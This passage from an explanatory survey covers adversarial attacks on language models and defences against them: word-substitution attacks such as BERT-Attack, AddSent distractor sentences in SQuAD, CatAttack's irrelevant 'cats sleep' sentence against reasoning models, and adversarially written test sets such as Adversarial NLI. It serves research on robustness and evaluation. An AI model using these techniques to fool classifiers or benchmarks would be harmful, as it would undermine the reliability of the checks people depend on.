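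*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes a modified version of BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words that fit the context. The modified version doubles the number of suggestions per word from 36 to 72 and lowers the threshold for accepting one. Against a BERT classifier on propaganda sentences, the success rate rose from 0.69 to 0.80 and the similarity of meaning fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, so the overall score rose from 0.43 to 0.49.

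Lewoniewski and colleagues acknowledge that the additional words were less related to the originals. An entry can therefore improve its score by loosening its filters, provided this barely changes the BLEURT result. If changing one word fails, the team's full method replaces more words and drops the filter on candidates.

### Training on the altered texts

The simplest defence is to add altered texts to the training data with their original labels. Jin and colleagues did this with film-review sentences and retrained BERT, whose accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment, training five models on each version of the data, and found no significant change in robustness. Results varied so much between runs that they suspect the earlier improvement came from training only one model of each kind. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered BERT's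 accuracy on ordinary sentences, while adding those from the stricter attack slightly raised it.

Wrong labels may explain some of that difference. If "pompous" replaces "powerful" and the training label remains positive, the model learns to ignore a change that should alter the label. This would reduce measured over-sensitivity by making the model over-invariant.

The trade-off Chen and colleagues found between synonym and antonym attacks is a side effect of this kind. Their synonym attack could change any number of words, but the antonym attack could change only one.

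Their synonym training used SAFER, a method that does not query the model. The table compares it with three other kinds of training for RoBERTa on MultiNLI. In ordinary adversarial training, an attack searches for swaps that fool the model. The last row shows Chen's remedy.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
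| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Contrastive training | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Adversarial training does not show the clear trade-off that SAFER does. It cut the synonym attack's success rate by about 11 points, while the antonym attack's rose by only one. On a dataset where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, adversarial training even lowered the antonym attack's success rate against BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%, while SAFER raised it to 50.1%. These results suggest that the trade-off depends on the training method and may be worst when a model becomes very resistant to synonym attacks.

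The effect also depends on the kind of edit. Chen and colleagues tested adding or removing a negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". SAFER made models more likely to miss such changes in question pairs, but they found no significant effect on MultiNLI.

### Pulling synonyms closer and pushing antonyms away

A network turns a text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before it chooses a label. Chen and colleagues found that after normal training or SAFER, the representations of the synonym and antonym versions both lay close to the original's. A model that gives nearby representations the same label will then tend to wrongly give the antonym version the original's label.

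Their remedy, which they call Balanced Adversarial Training, uses contrastive learning, a way of training a network to place similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The version in the table adds this quantity to the usual training loss:

λ · max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)).

Here x_syn is a version of the text with synonyms, x_ant is a version with an antonym, and d is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1. The constant λ sets the weight of the quantity in the brackets, and m is a margin, set to 1. If the synonym version is at a distance of 0.1 from the original text and the antonym version is at 0.2, the quantity is 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Moving the antonym version out to 0.8 reduces it to 0.3, and moving the synonym version closer reduces it further.

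For RoBERTa on MultiNLI, contrastive training reduced the success rate of the antonym attack far more than that of the synonym attack. The pattern was similar for question pairs, where the antonym attack's success rate fell from 40.5% to 13.0% and the synonym attack's from 18.9% to 16.9%. Contrastive training therefore helps mostly by reducing over-invariance.

The test attacks use the same kinds of swap as the training, so we can't tell whether the model would do better on other edits that change the gold label, such as a different date or quantity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of attack need further study. Their extra loss also teaches the model only that the antonym version is different, without giving its correct label, whereas training on contrast edits would include the new label.

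### Antonyms that leave the gold label unchanged

Replacing a word with its antonym often changes the meaning of a sentence without changing the correct answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and the hypothesis is "we should have some outdoor activities". Replacing "great" with "bad" makes the premise odd, but the hypothesis still follows from it. A model that keeps its answer is right, but the antonym attack counts the model as fooled.

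This is the reverse of the "kid" and "girl" problem, where a synonym attack looks for edits that change the model's answer and so tends to find ones that really change the gold label. An antonym attack looks for edits that don't change the model's answer, so it tends to find ones that leave the gold label the same.

Chen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by leaving out neutral pairs and attacking only duplicates among the question pairs. They say antonym swaps change the meaning most of the time, but they don't report how often the gold label changes. The success rates of 56% and 67% therefore probably overstate over-invariance.

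The rise from 56% to 67% under SAFER is harder to dismiss, because both models were tested on swaps from the same list of antonyms. Harmless antonyms alone would not explain why one model missed more swaps, unless SAFER had also made that model better at recognising the harmless ones.

The fall to 33% under contrastive training is more ambiguous. This training pushes every antonym version away from the original, including those that keep the same gold label, such as the one about the weather. A model could therefore learn to change its answer whenever a word is replaced with its antonym. The antonym attack would then succeed less often, but some of the improvement would be new over-sensitivity. Having people label the altered pairs, as in the checks on synonym attacks, would show how much of the improvement is real.

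## Distracting sentences added to reading-comprehension passages

Synonym swaps can accidentally change a text's meaning. In 2017, Jia and Liang avoided this by leaving the text as it was and adding a sentence to the end that didn't change the right answer. They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which the answer is always a stretch of words from the paragraph. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 on the original passages to 36.4 on the lengthened ones.

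Each example consists of a paragraph p, a question q and an answer a. The test replaces p with p + s, where s is a sentence that does not contradict a. Jia and Liang put s last because readers expect a first sentence to introduce the topic, and a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

### How AddSent writes a distractor

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. The example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

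1. Change the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The method has 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person. For this question, it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
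4. Have five paid workers each correct the grammar, and have three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. This leaves up to five sentences.

AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If step 1 changes no words or no sentence survives step 4, AddSent leaves the example unchanged.

Step 1 keeps the original answer correct, since a fact about NBC's foreign business cannot answer a question about ABC's domestic business. Jia and Liang read 100 of the distractors that had fooled one system and found only one that could be read as answering the question. In that one, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which did not change the meaning.

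### What access to the model adds

AddOneSent uses the same pool of sentences but picks one at random, so it is model-agnostic. AddAny builds its own distractor and needs much more access to the model. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one at a time. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 most. With a 12-word question, one pass takes about 320 queries, and the full search can take nearly 6,000. AddAny also needs the model's probabilities for different answers, because the model's answer often stays the same until the search has almost succeeded.

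The table shows the average F1 of the four systems on which Jia and Liang ran every method, using 1,000 questions.

| Test | Information from the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | None | 75.6 |
| AddOneSent | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Answers to up to five versions | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Answer probabilities for up to thousands of versions | 6.7 |

AddSent lowers the average score by 44.3 points and AddOneSent by 32.2, so about 73% of AddSent's effect doesn't depend on consulting the model (about 74% across all sixteen systems). The comparison isolates the effect of consulting the model because the two methods use the same sentences and differ only in how they choose among them.

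When Jia and Liang tested each system on the sentences that AddSent had chosen for the other three, the average was 36.1. About 7 of the remaining 12 points therefore come from sentences that are harder for all four systems, and about 5 come from choosing sentences specifically for the system being tested.

AddAny's sentences are much more specific to one system. Systems averaged 51.0 on sentences computed for another system, compared with 6.7 on sentences computed for the system being tested. The 25-point gap between AddSent and AddAny cannot be attributed to extra queries alone, because AddAny also drops the requirement that the distractor be grammatical and produces strings of words with no clear meaning.

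### Why people scored lower on AddSent

Jia and Liang had three paid workers answer each question about the passages and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 on AddSent.

People's 13.1-point drop on AddSent mostly reflects how the test counts mistakes. People make occasional errors on any passage, and AddSent records their worst result over up to five versions of each question. If five groups of workers each erred independently on 10% of questions, about 41% of questions (1 − 0.9⁵) would have at least one error, even if the added sentences had no effect. The actual loss is smaller, probably because people tend to err on the same hard questions and some questions have fewer than five versions.

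People see only one version in AddOneSent, so the 3.4-point drop is the better estimate of how much the added sentences distract them. When people answered the original correctly but the AddSent version wrongly, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four systems.

### Over-sensitive or "overstable"

Adding a distracting sentence changes the models' answers although the right answer stays the same, which is over-sensitivity. But Jia and Liang call the problem "overstability", their word for over-invariance, because the models treat a sentence about something else as if it answered the question.

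Both descriptions can be right, because they use different pivots. Suppose a model counts how many of the question's six content words (ABC, division, handles, domestic, television, distribution) appear in each sentence, and takes its answer from the sentence with the most. The distractor contains four. If the sentence with the real answer is worded differently and contains only three, adding the distractor changes the model's answer to "Central Park". This is over-sensitivity when the original passage is the pivot.

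Suppose the pivot is instead a passage in which only the sentence "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution" answers the question, and the model correctly returns "Central Park". If we change "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", the passage no longer answers the question. The model still returns "Central Park", an over-invariance error, because no other sentence has more words in common with the question.

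The second comparison would be unfair to the systems of 2017, because they had to return a span of the passage and could not reject a question as unanswerable. AddSent avoids this problem by leaving the real answer in the passage, so the model always has a correct span to choose.

Over-sensitivity is the right description for scoring the test, but only overstability explains why the model chooses the wrong answer. Overstability is also consistent with which questions are vulnerable. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases in which the strongest of the four systems resisted the distractor, but only 11.8% of those in which the distractor fooled it. Step 1 always changes at least one word, which in a short question may leave the distractor with little resemblance to the question.

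But overstability doesn't explain everything. A variant of AddAny that used only common words, without drawing on the question, still lowered the average to 46.1. Such a string doesn't resemble a sentence that answers the question, so the drop looks more like over-sensitivity to irrelevant text.

The two descriptions have also led to confusion in later work. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, put AddSent among "semantic different" examples, on which a model wrongly keeps the same answer. This fits their example of replacing "America" with "Canada" in a question about New York, after which the passage no longer answers the question. But on AddSent examples, the model should keep its answer and fails to.

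### Retraining on distractors

Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the training questions and retrained one system on the original and altered passages together. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the test slightly, moving the distractor to the start of the passage and using different fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained system scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the familiar fake answers.

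Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, found the same failure in a stronger system. They also trained a version of it on more varied distractors, which could appear anywhere in the passage and used real answers to other questions as fake answers.

| Training data | Original passages | AddSent | Distractor first, different fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|
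| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

Varying the distractor's position during training mattered more than varying the fake answers. A system trained on varied fake answers, but with the distractor always at the end, scored 79.5 when the test distractor was at the end and 52.0 when it was at the start. A system trained with random positions but fixed fake answers lost only about 3 points when the test used new fake answers.

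Wang and Bansal trace the weakness to SQuAD, where most questions resemble the sentence that contains the answer, so choosing the most similar sentence usually works. Training on distractors supplies counterexamples, but distractors that are too uniform also give the system a new shortcut. Wang and Bansal's final system, trained on varied distractors and given information about synonyms and antonyms, scored 78.9 on AddSent. Of its remaining errors, 63.7% were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor.

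Training on distractors can also cause another kind of over-sensitivity. When Zhou and colleagues trained BERT only on AddSent passages and unanswerable questions, its F1 on passages and questions with synonyms swapped in was 26.4, compared with 73.1 after ordinary training. The unanswerable questions may explain some of this drop, since they could have taught BERT to reject questions too readily. Training on originals, distractors and synonyms together raised BERT's score on both kinds of test, to 84.1 and 76.5. Two older systems trained the same way lost a few points on synonyms.

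### Later systems on the same test

Language models pre-trained on large amounts of ordinary text before learning a task recovered much of the lost performance. Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) collected the scores below because papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

| System | Year | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
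| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

The loss on AddSent fell from 42 points to 23, then to 20, and had shrunk further by 2023. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 89.1 on AddOneSent and 86.5 on AddSent for DeBERTa-large, a later model in the BERT family. The first score is about the same as the paid workers' 89.2. The second is 7 points higher than theirs, but this is weak evidence that DeBERTa-large reads these passages better than people do, because the workers' AddSent score includes so many ordinary mistakes.

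### Irrelevant text in problems for large language models

Large language models can answer questions without training on a particular dataset, so researchers have moved on to harder tasks and longer distractions. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems without changing the correct answers. For reading tasks, *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added fake paragraphs to questions that require combining several facts. On a sample of 250 questions, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

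*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It adds three kinds of irrelevant material to problems from eleven datasets: a random document, a random chat history, and a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question. The table shows scores on Musique (questions that need several facts from a set of documents), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME25 (competition mathematics problems).

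| Model | Dataset | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME25 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Musique | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME25 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
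| gpt-oss-120b | Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME25 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |

Gemini's scores on Musique fit the overstability diagnosis, since random text barely affected them but text that resembled the question lowered them by 50 points. Its scores on GPQA don't fit, because most of the loss didn't depend on resemblance. A random document or chat already lowered them by 12 points, and text that resembled the question lowered them by only about 2 more. A single average for each model would hide this difference.

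The drops may also include cases where the model was not at fault. Lee and colleagues filtered out additions that helped to solve the problem, but this filter does not check whether an addition contradicts the right answer, as Jia and Liang did by hand. Checking for contradictions matters most for the look-alikes, since a convincing false document could make the right answer to a reading question unclear.

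Their headline figure of a drop of up to 80% also needs care. It comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is a relative fall in the harmonic mean of the eleven scores. A single score near zero pulls a harmonic mean down sharply, and this model scored 0.8 on one tool-use task with look-alikes. The ordinary average of its scores fell from about 48 to about 27, a relative drop of 45%.

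Accuracy also fell substantially in two recent tests on mathematics problems in Bangla. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when a problem included two irrelevant facts. *DAGGER* (2026) compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small ordinary model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset, while the reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points and used about five times as much text per problem. The most disruptive additions gave quantities for a different person or thing from the one in the question, with error rates of 46% to 94% across models. These additions resemble AddSent's sentences, which swap one name for another.

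None of these additions came from a search against the model under test. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduces CatAttack, which searches against a different model. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o proposed distracting sentences, a judge model checked their effect on the cheaper DeepSeek V3, and the researchers then tried the best on stronger models such as DeepSeek R1. The same sentence works for any mathematics problem. Appending "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

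CatAttack therefore targets DeepSeek V3, and its sentences reach other models only by transfer, like the AddSent sentences that Jia and Liang tried on systems they had not targeted. The sentence about cats shares no words with a typical mathematics problem, so overstability is unlikely to explain its effect. Rajeev and colleagues report that wrong answers from DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model derived from it became more than 300% more likely. Such ratios can make a small loss in accuracy look large. For example, if a model's error rate rose by 300%, from 2% to 8%, its accuracy would fall only from 98% to 92%.

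Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the scores may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026. Training may also reduce the problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues built synthetic arithmetic problems with controlled distractors and found that training on strong distractors improved performance, including on kinds of problem not covered in training.

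Lee and colleagues found that prompting did little for Qwen3-4B and that fine-tuning it on examples with distractors lowered its average score. They then used reinforcement learning, adding a reward for picking out the helpful information during reasoning. With look-alikes present, the model's GPQA score rose from 20.8 to 36.8, but its Musique score rose only from 17.5 to 20.5. The GPQA gain may partly reflect better science reasoning in general, since training with a reward for correct answers alone had already raised that score to 29.5.

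## Questions written or kept because a model got them wrong

Jia and Liang's AddSent tried up to five distracting sentences on a model and kept the most damaging one, but each test item still began as an ordinary question and passage. Researchers can also use a model's errors to decide which items to include. People can write new examples while a model answers them and keep only the ones it gets wrong, or a program can remove existing examples that a model answers easily.

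### Writing until the model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid online workers to try to write natural language inference examples that a model would get wrong. Each worker received a premise and a target label ("definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither) and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The model then predicted a label, and the worker saw the probability it gave each one. If the model was right, the worker tried again with the same premise and label, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people labelled the example, and a third broke the tie if they didn't both agree with the writer.

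One premise describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left while the crowd chanted its name. The worker's hypothesis, that the crowd "believed they knew the name of the goose", is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither".

Nie and colleagues collected examples in three rounds. In the first, workers tried to fool BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second used a stronger model, RoBERTa-Large, in several copies that differed only in their random starting points. Each attempt went to one copy at random, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round used RoBERTa copies that had also been trained on the second round's examples, and it added premises from news, fiction and other sources to the Wikipedia passages. Every test example fooled the model and passed the human check.

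Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, did the same for SQuAD-style questions about passages. The worker wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model won if its answer had an F1 above 40% against the worker's, so "New York City" would count as correct if the worker had highlighted "New York". They collected 12,000 questions against each of BiDAF (a reading system from before BERT), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

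The Dynabench website made this an ongoing process for four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. New rounds use the strongest models available, and anyone can try to write examples that those models get wrong.

### Removing what a model finds easy

Filtering needs no new writing. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted a filtering algorithm called AFLite so that it removes easy examples from a test set:

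1. Choose an adversary model, train it on a small part of the task's training data, and use it to compute an internal representation of every example.
2. Split the training examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the representations in one part.
3. Run all the simple classifiers on the test examples, and remove every test example that more than a set share of them get right. Remove the easiest training examples too.
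4. Repeat with what remains until a round removes few examples.

With most adversary models, the first round alone removed more than half of the test set.

The adversary only supplies the representations that simple classifiers use to answer the questions, so a model can score above zero on the remaining examples even if it was the adversary. Bowman warns that such filtering can still distort scores by an arbitrary amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure.

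### Errors without a neighbourhood

A contrast set edits a pivot example to show where the true boundary runs around it. An adversarially written example needs no pivot, so we know only that the model's prediction f(x) differs from the true label O(x) at one input x. The model's boundary is wrong there, but we don't know whether the model is over-sensitive or over-invariant, because both definitions compare two nearby inputs.

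The worker who wrote about the goose suspected that the word "believed" had made the model treat the hypothesis as uncertain. We could test this by changing the hypothesis to "The crowd chanted the name of the goose", which has the same gold label. If the model got that version right, it would be over-sensitive to the change in wording. But Adversarial NLI does not include that version, so the worker's explanation remains a guess.

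*Dynabench* suggests that examples collected because a model got them wrong appear to lie closer to its decision boundary. But an error shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, not how far away the boundary is. If a model confidently gets a whole type of question wrong, a question of that type may need large changes before the model's answer changes.

The examples are also an uneven sample of the model's errors, because workers look for errors they can find quickly. An expert sorted 500 examples from each round of Adversarial NLI by the reasoning they required. Between the first and third rounds, the share involving numbers and quantities fell from 38% to 10%, while the share involving outside knowledge or additional facts rose from 53% to 63%. A change in score between rounds may therefore partly reflect a change in subject matter.

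Examples written with a model in the loop can still have a pivot. In Dynabench's hate-speech task, writers made a minimal edit that reversed the label for about half of the entries in the second, third and fourth rounds. The resulting pairs provide some of the information that a contrast set does, but the writers could see the model's answers, unlike the editors of Gardner's contrast sets.

### Why the target model scores zero

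Bowman argues that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless as measures of ability. If a model makes any errors, someone can in principle collect enough of them to fill a test, and the model will score zero on it.

Suppose a model answers 99.9% of a million questions correctly. It would score 0% on a test made from its 1,000 errors. A model that answers only 60% of the questions correctly would also score 0% on a test made from its own errors. A third model that shares 900 of the first model's errors would score 10% on the first model's test, however well it does on the other 999,000 questions.

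The scores from Adversarial NLI show this effect. The table gives the accuracy of two models, both trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Guessing would score 33% on each round.

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (written against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

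RoBERTa does better than BERT on ordinary examples and much better on the first round, but worse on the two rounds that workers wrote to fool RoBERTa. The exact models that the workers faced in those rounds, which had been trained on additional data, scored 19.3% and 20.4%. These scores are above zero only because there were several copies of each model, and an example that fooled one copy did not always fool the others.

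Retraining a model helps show how many of its errors are particular to one copy. Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original BERT got none of the questions written against it exactly right, because only questions it missed were kept. The new copies got an average of 19.7% exactly right, so the original had missed about a fifth of the questions by chance. On average, the new copies still missed the other four-fifths, so most of the weaknesses that workers found came from the type of model and its training.

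Selecting questions this way can lower a person's score too. Bowman notes that even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority label, because many disagreements in language tasks are matters of judgement. On a test made up of only those examples, that person would score 0%.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

A test could rank models correctly even if its absolute scores were meaningless, and Bowman treats ranking as a largely separate issue. Phang and colleagues tested this with 18 models on two inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and two datasets of multiple-choice common-sense questions. They filtered each test set using each model in turn as the adversary, then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

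Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but when the strongest version of DeBERTa was the adversary, none scored above 45% on the remaining examples.

The order of the models changed with the choice of adversary, especially on the two inference datasets. Some of this change is probably noise. Under strong adversaries, scores on those datasets fell between about 35% and 45%, and 18 models spread evenly over that range would be about 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 examples, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neighbouring models could easily swap places by chance. On the common-sense datasets, where scores stayed farther above guessing, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

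Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when tested on questions that its own pretrained version had filtered, and none rose. (The weakest models had little or no room to fall.) Noise doesn't explain this pattern. Comparing two models is therefore unfair if one of them, or a close relative, was the adversary.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in Adversarial NLI and in the questions from Bartolo's group, but their 18 models included only two of the adversaries used to build those datasets, so they draw no strong conclusion. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a test is. An adversary made of several different models might spread the disadvantage more evenly across models, but it would cost more to run.

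### How wrong labels accumulate

Choosing questions because a model got them wrong also selects for questions with wrong labels. When the gold label is wrong, a good model will usually give a different answer, which the procedure counts as an error.

Suppose people write 1,000 items and 5% of them have the wrong label. The model's answer differs from the label on 90% of the mislabeled items and 10% of the correctly labeled ones. The test keeps only the items where the answer and the label differ.

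| | Items written | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 50 | 45 |
| Right label | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Of the 140 items kept, 45 (about 32%) have the wrong label, so a model that agreed with people on every item would score only 68% on this test.

More generally, let e be the share of items written with a wrong label, r the share of wrong labels that the model rejects, and w the share of sound items that it gets wrong. The share of kept items with wrong labels is

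e·r ÷ (e·r + (1 − e)·w).

The share of kept questions with wrong labels grows as models improve. If writers mislabel 5% of their questions, and a model rejects 98% of the wrong labels and errs on only 2% of the correctly labeled questions, then 72% of the kept questions are mislabeled. If the model never errs, every kept question is mislabeled. Likewise, a synonym substitution that appears to fool a perfect model must have changed the correct label.

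Having other people check the items can remove many of the wrong labels. In the first example, suppose the checkers catch 80% of the wrong labels and mistakenly throw out 10% of the sound items. About 9 mislabelled items and 86 sound ones remain, so the share of wrong labels falls from 32% to about 10%.

In Adversarial NLI, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of examples across the three rounds, but the checkers confirmed the model's error on only 9.5%, so about half of the apparent errors failed the check. Some of the rejected labels were probably reasonable ones on which people differed, so half is not an estimate of how many labels were wrong. Of the 500 examples per round that the expert later sorted, only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

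The finished set still includes some examples whose labels the checkers disagreed on. In one, the premise contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones, and the hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The gold label is "definitely incorrect", and the model predicted "definitely correct". Two of the three checkers agreed with the gold label, but the third chose "neither".

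A check can also remove valid questions because they are hard. Bartolo and colleagues kept a question in their test sets only if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. This removed about 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15% of those against BERT and 17% of those against RoBERTa. They acknowledge that some of the removed questions were valid.

Filtering an existing dataset includes no such check unless someone adds one. Phang and colleagues filtered SNLI and MultiNLI examples that five people had labelled, with at least three agreeing on each. Stronger adversary models left examples on which the labellers had agreed less. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for these examples and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of people's answers, since a single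 majority label hides the disagreement.

### A randomised study of the writing itself

People also write questions differently when they are trying to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, measured the effect in a study of 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions while others checked them. They randomly assigned the writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA (another model in the BERT family) or to write with no model present. All three groups received the same passages and base pay, and wrote five questions per passage. Writers facing a model also earned a bonus for each question that fooled it, which could double their pay.

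Kaushik and colleagues studied how useful the questions were as training data. For each passage with at least one question that had fooled BERT, they took all the questions that had fooled it, then randomly drew the same number from all the questions written against BERT and the same number from those written without a model. This gave three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. They did the same for ELECTRA, trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets, and tested the models on other datasets.

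Training on adversarial data usually helped models on adversarial tests. On the questions that Bartolo's group had collected against RoBERTa, RoBERTa got 21.9% exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

BERT did significantly worse on 9 of 12 outside datasets after training on questions that had fooled it than after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six of them. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it got 35.1% exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on the ones that had fooled it. One exception was DROP, whose creators had also used a model in the loop.

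A random sample of the questions written to fool a model was typically better training data than the questions that did fool it. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Wrong labels could also contribute, because the questions that fooled the model should contain more of them, but the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

The writers adapted their questions to the model. Each set had 1,130 held-out questions. In the set written without a model, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in the set that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers learned to avoid them. A few writers broke the rules by asking about the passage as a piece of text. One asked which number in it was "one digit less" than the largest. A model's errors on such questions are real, but a test full of them gives a poor estimate of how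 well the model answers questions people ordinarily ask.

### The case for keeping a model in the loop

Supporters of these tests mostly accept that the questions are unusual. *Dynabench* treats that as the purpose, because it considers the worst case more important than the average one for systems used in critical settings. If a model gets nine ordinary examples in ten right, most of an ordinary test reveals little about its weaknesses. Writers who can see the model's answers can look directly for failures. Half of the checked examples in Adversarial NLI took less than about 2.6 minutes each to produce, similar to the one to three minutes that an expert usually needed for a contrast edit.

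The writers' success rate also avoids Bowman's objection, because it counts failed attempts. On premises from Wikipedia, the share of attempts that produced a confirmed model error fell from 18.3% in the first round of Adversarial NLI to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third, while the average number of tries per premise rose from 3.4 to 7.4. Unlike a score on the finished test, these figures are some evidence that the later models were harder to fool. The comparison is rough, since Nie and colleagues also raised the pay and the limit on tries after the first round.

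A new round can also replace a test that has become too easy for models. By the end of Bartolo and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's F1 on questions written against BiDAF was 73.2, close to the human score of 78.5. Nie and colleagues call their method a "moving post" because new rounds can replace old tests in this way. To keep rounds comparable, *Dynabench* recommends testing each new model on all the earlier rounds and on good static test sets.

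Questions written against an older, weaker model remain useful for training a stronger one. On questions written against RoBERTa, RoBERTa's F1 was 22.1 after training on 10,000 ordinary questions, 39.9 after training on 10,000 written against the much weaker BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on 10,000 written against RoBERTa itself. The harm that Kaushik and colleagues found tends to shrink when the training set includes ordinary data. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of an ordinary training set with Adversarial NLI examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most half a point.

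Checking every example is expensive. *Dynabench* puts the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and argues that the extra cost could be worthwhile if the tests stay difficult for longer. It also concedes that it cannot account for future models, and assumes that a varied group of good current models is close enough to the true boundary for its errors to be informative about later ones.

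### Humanity's Last Exam

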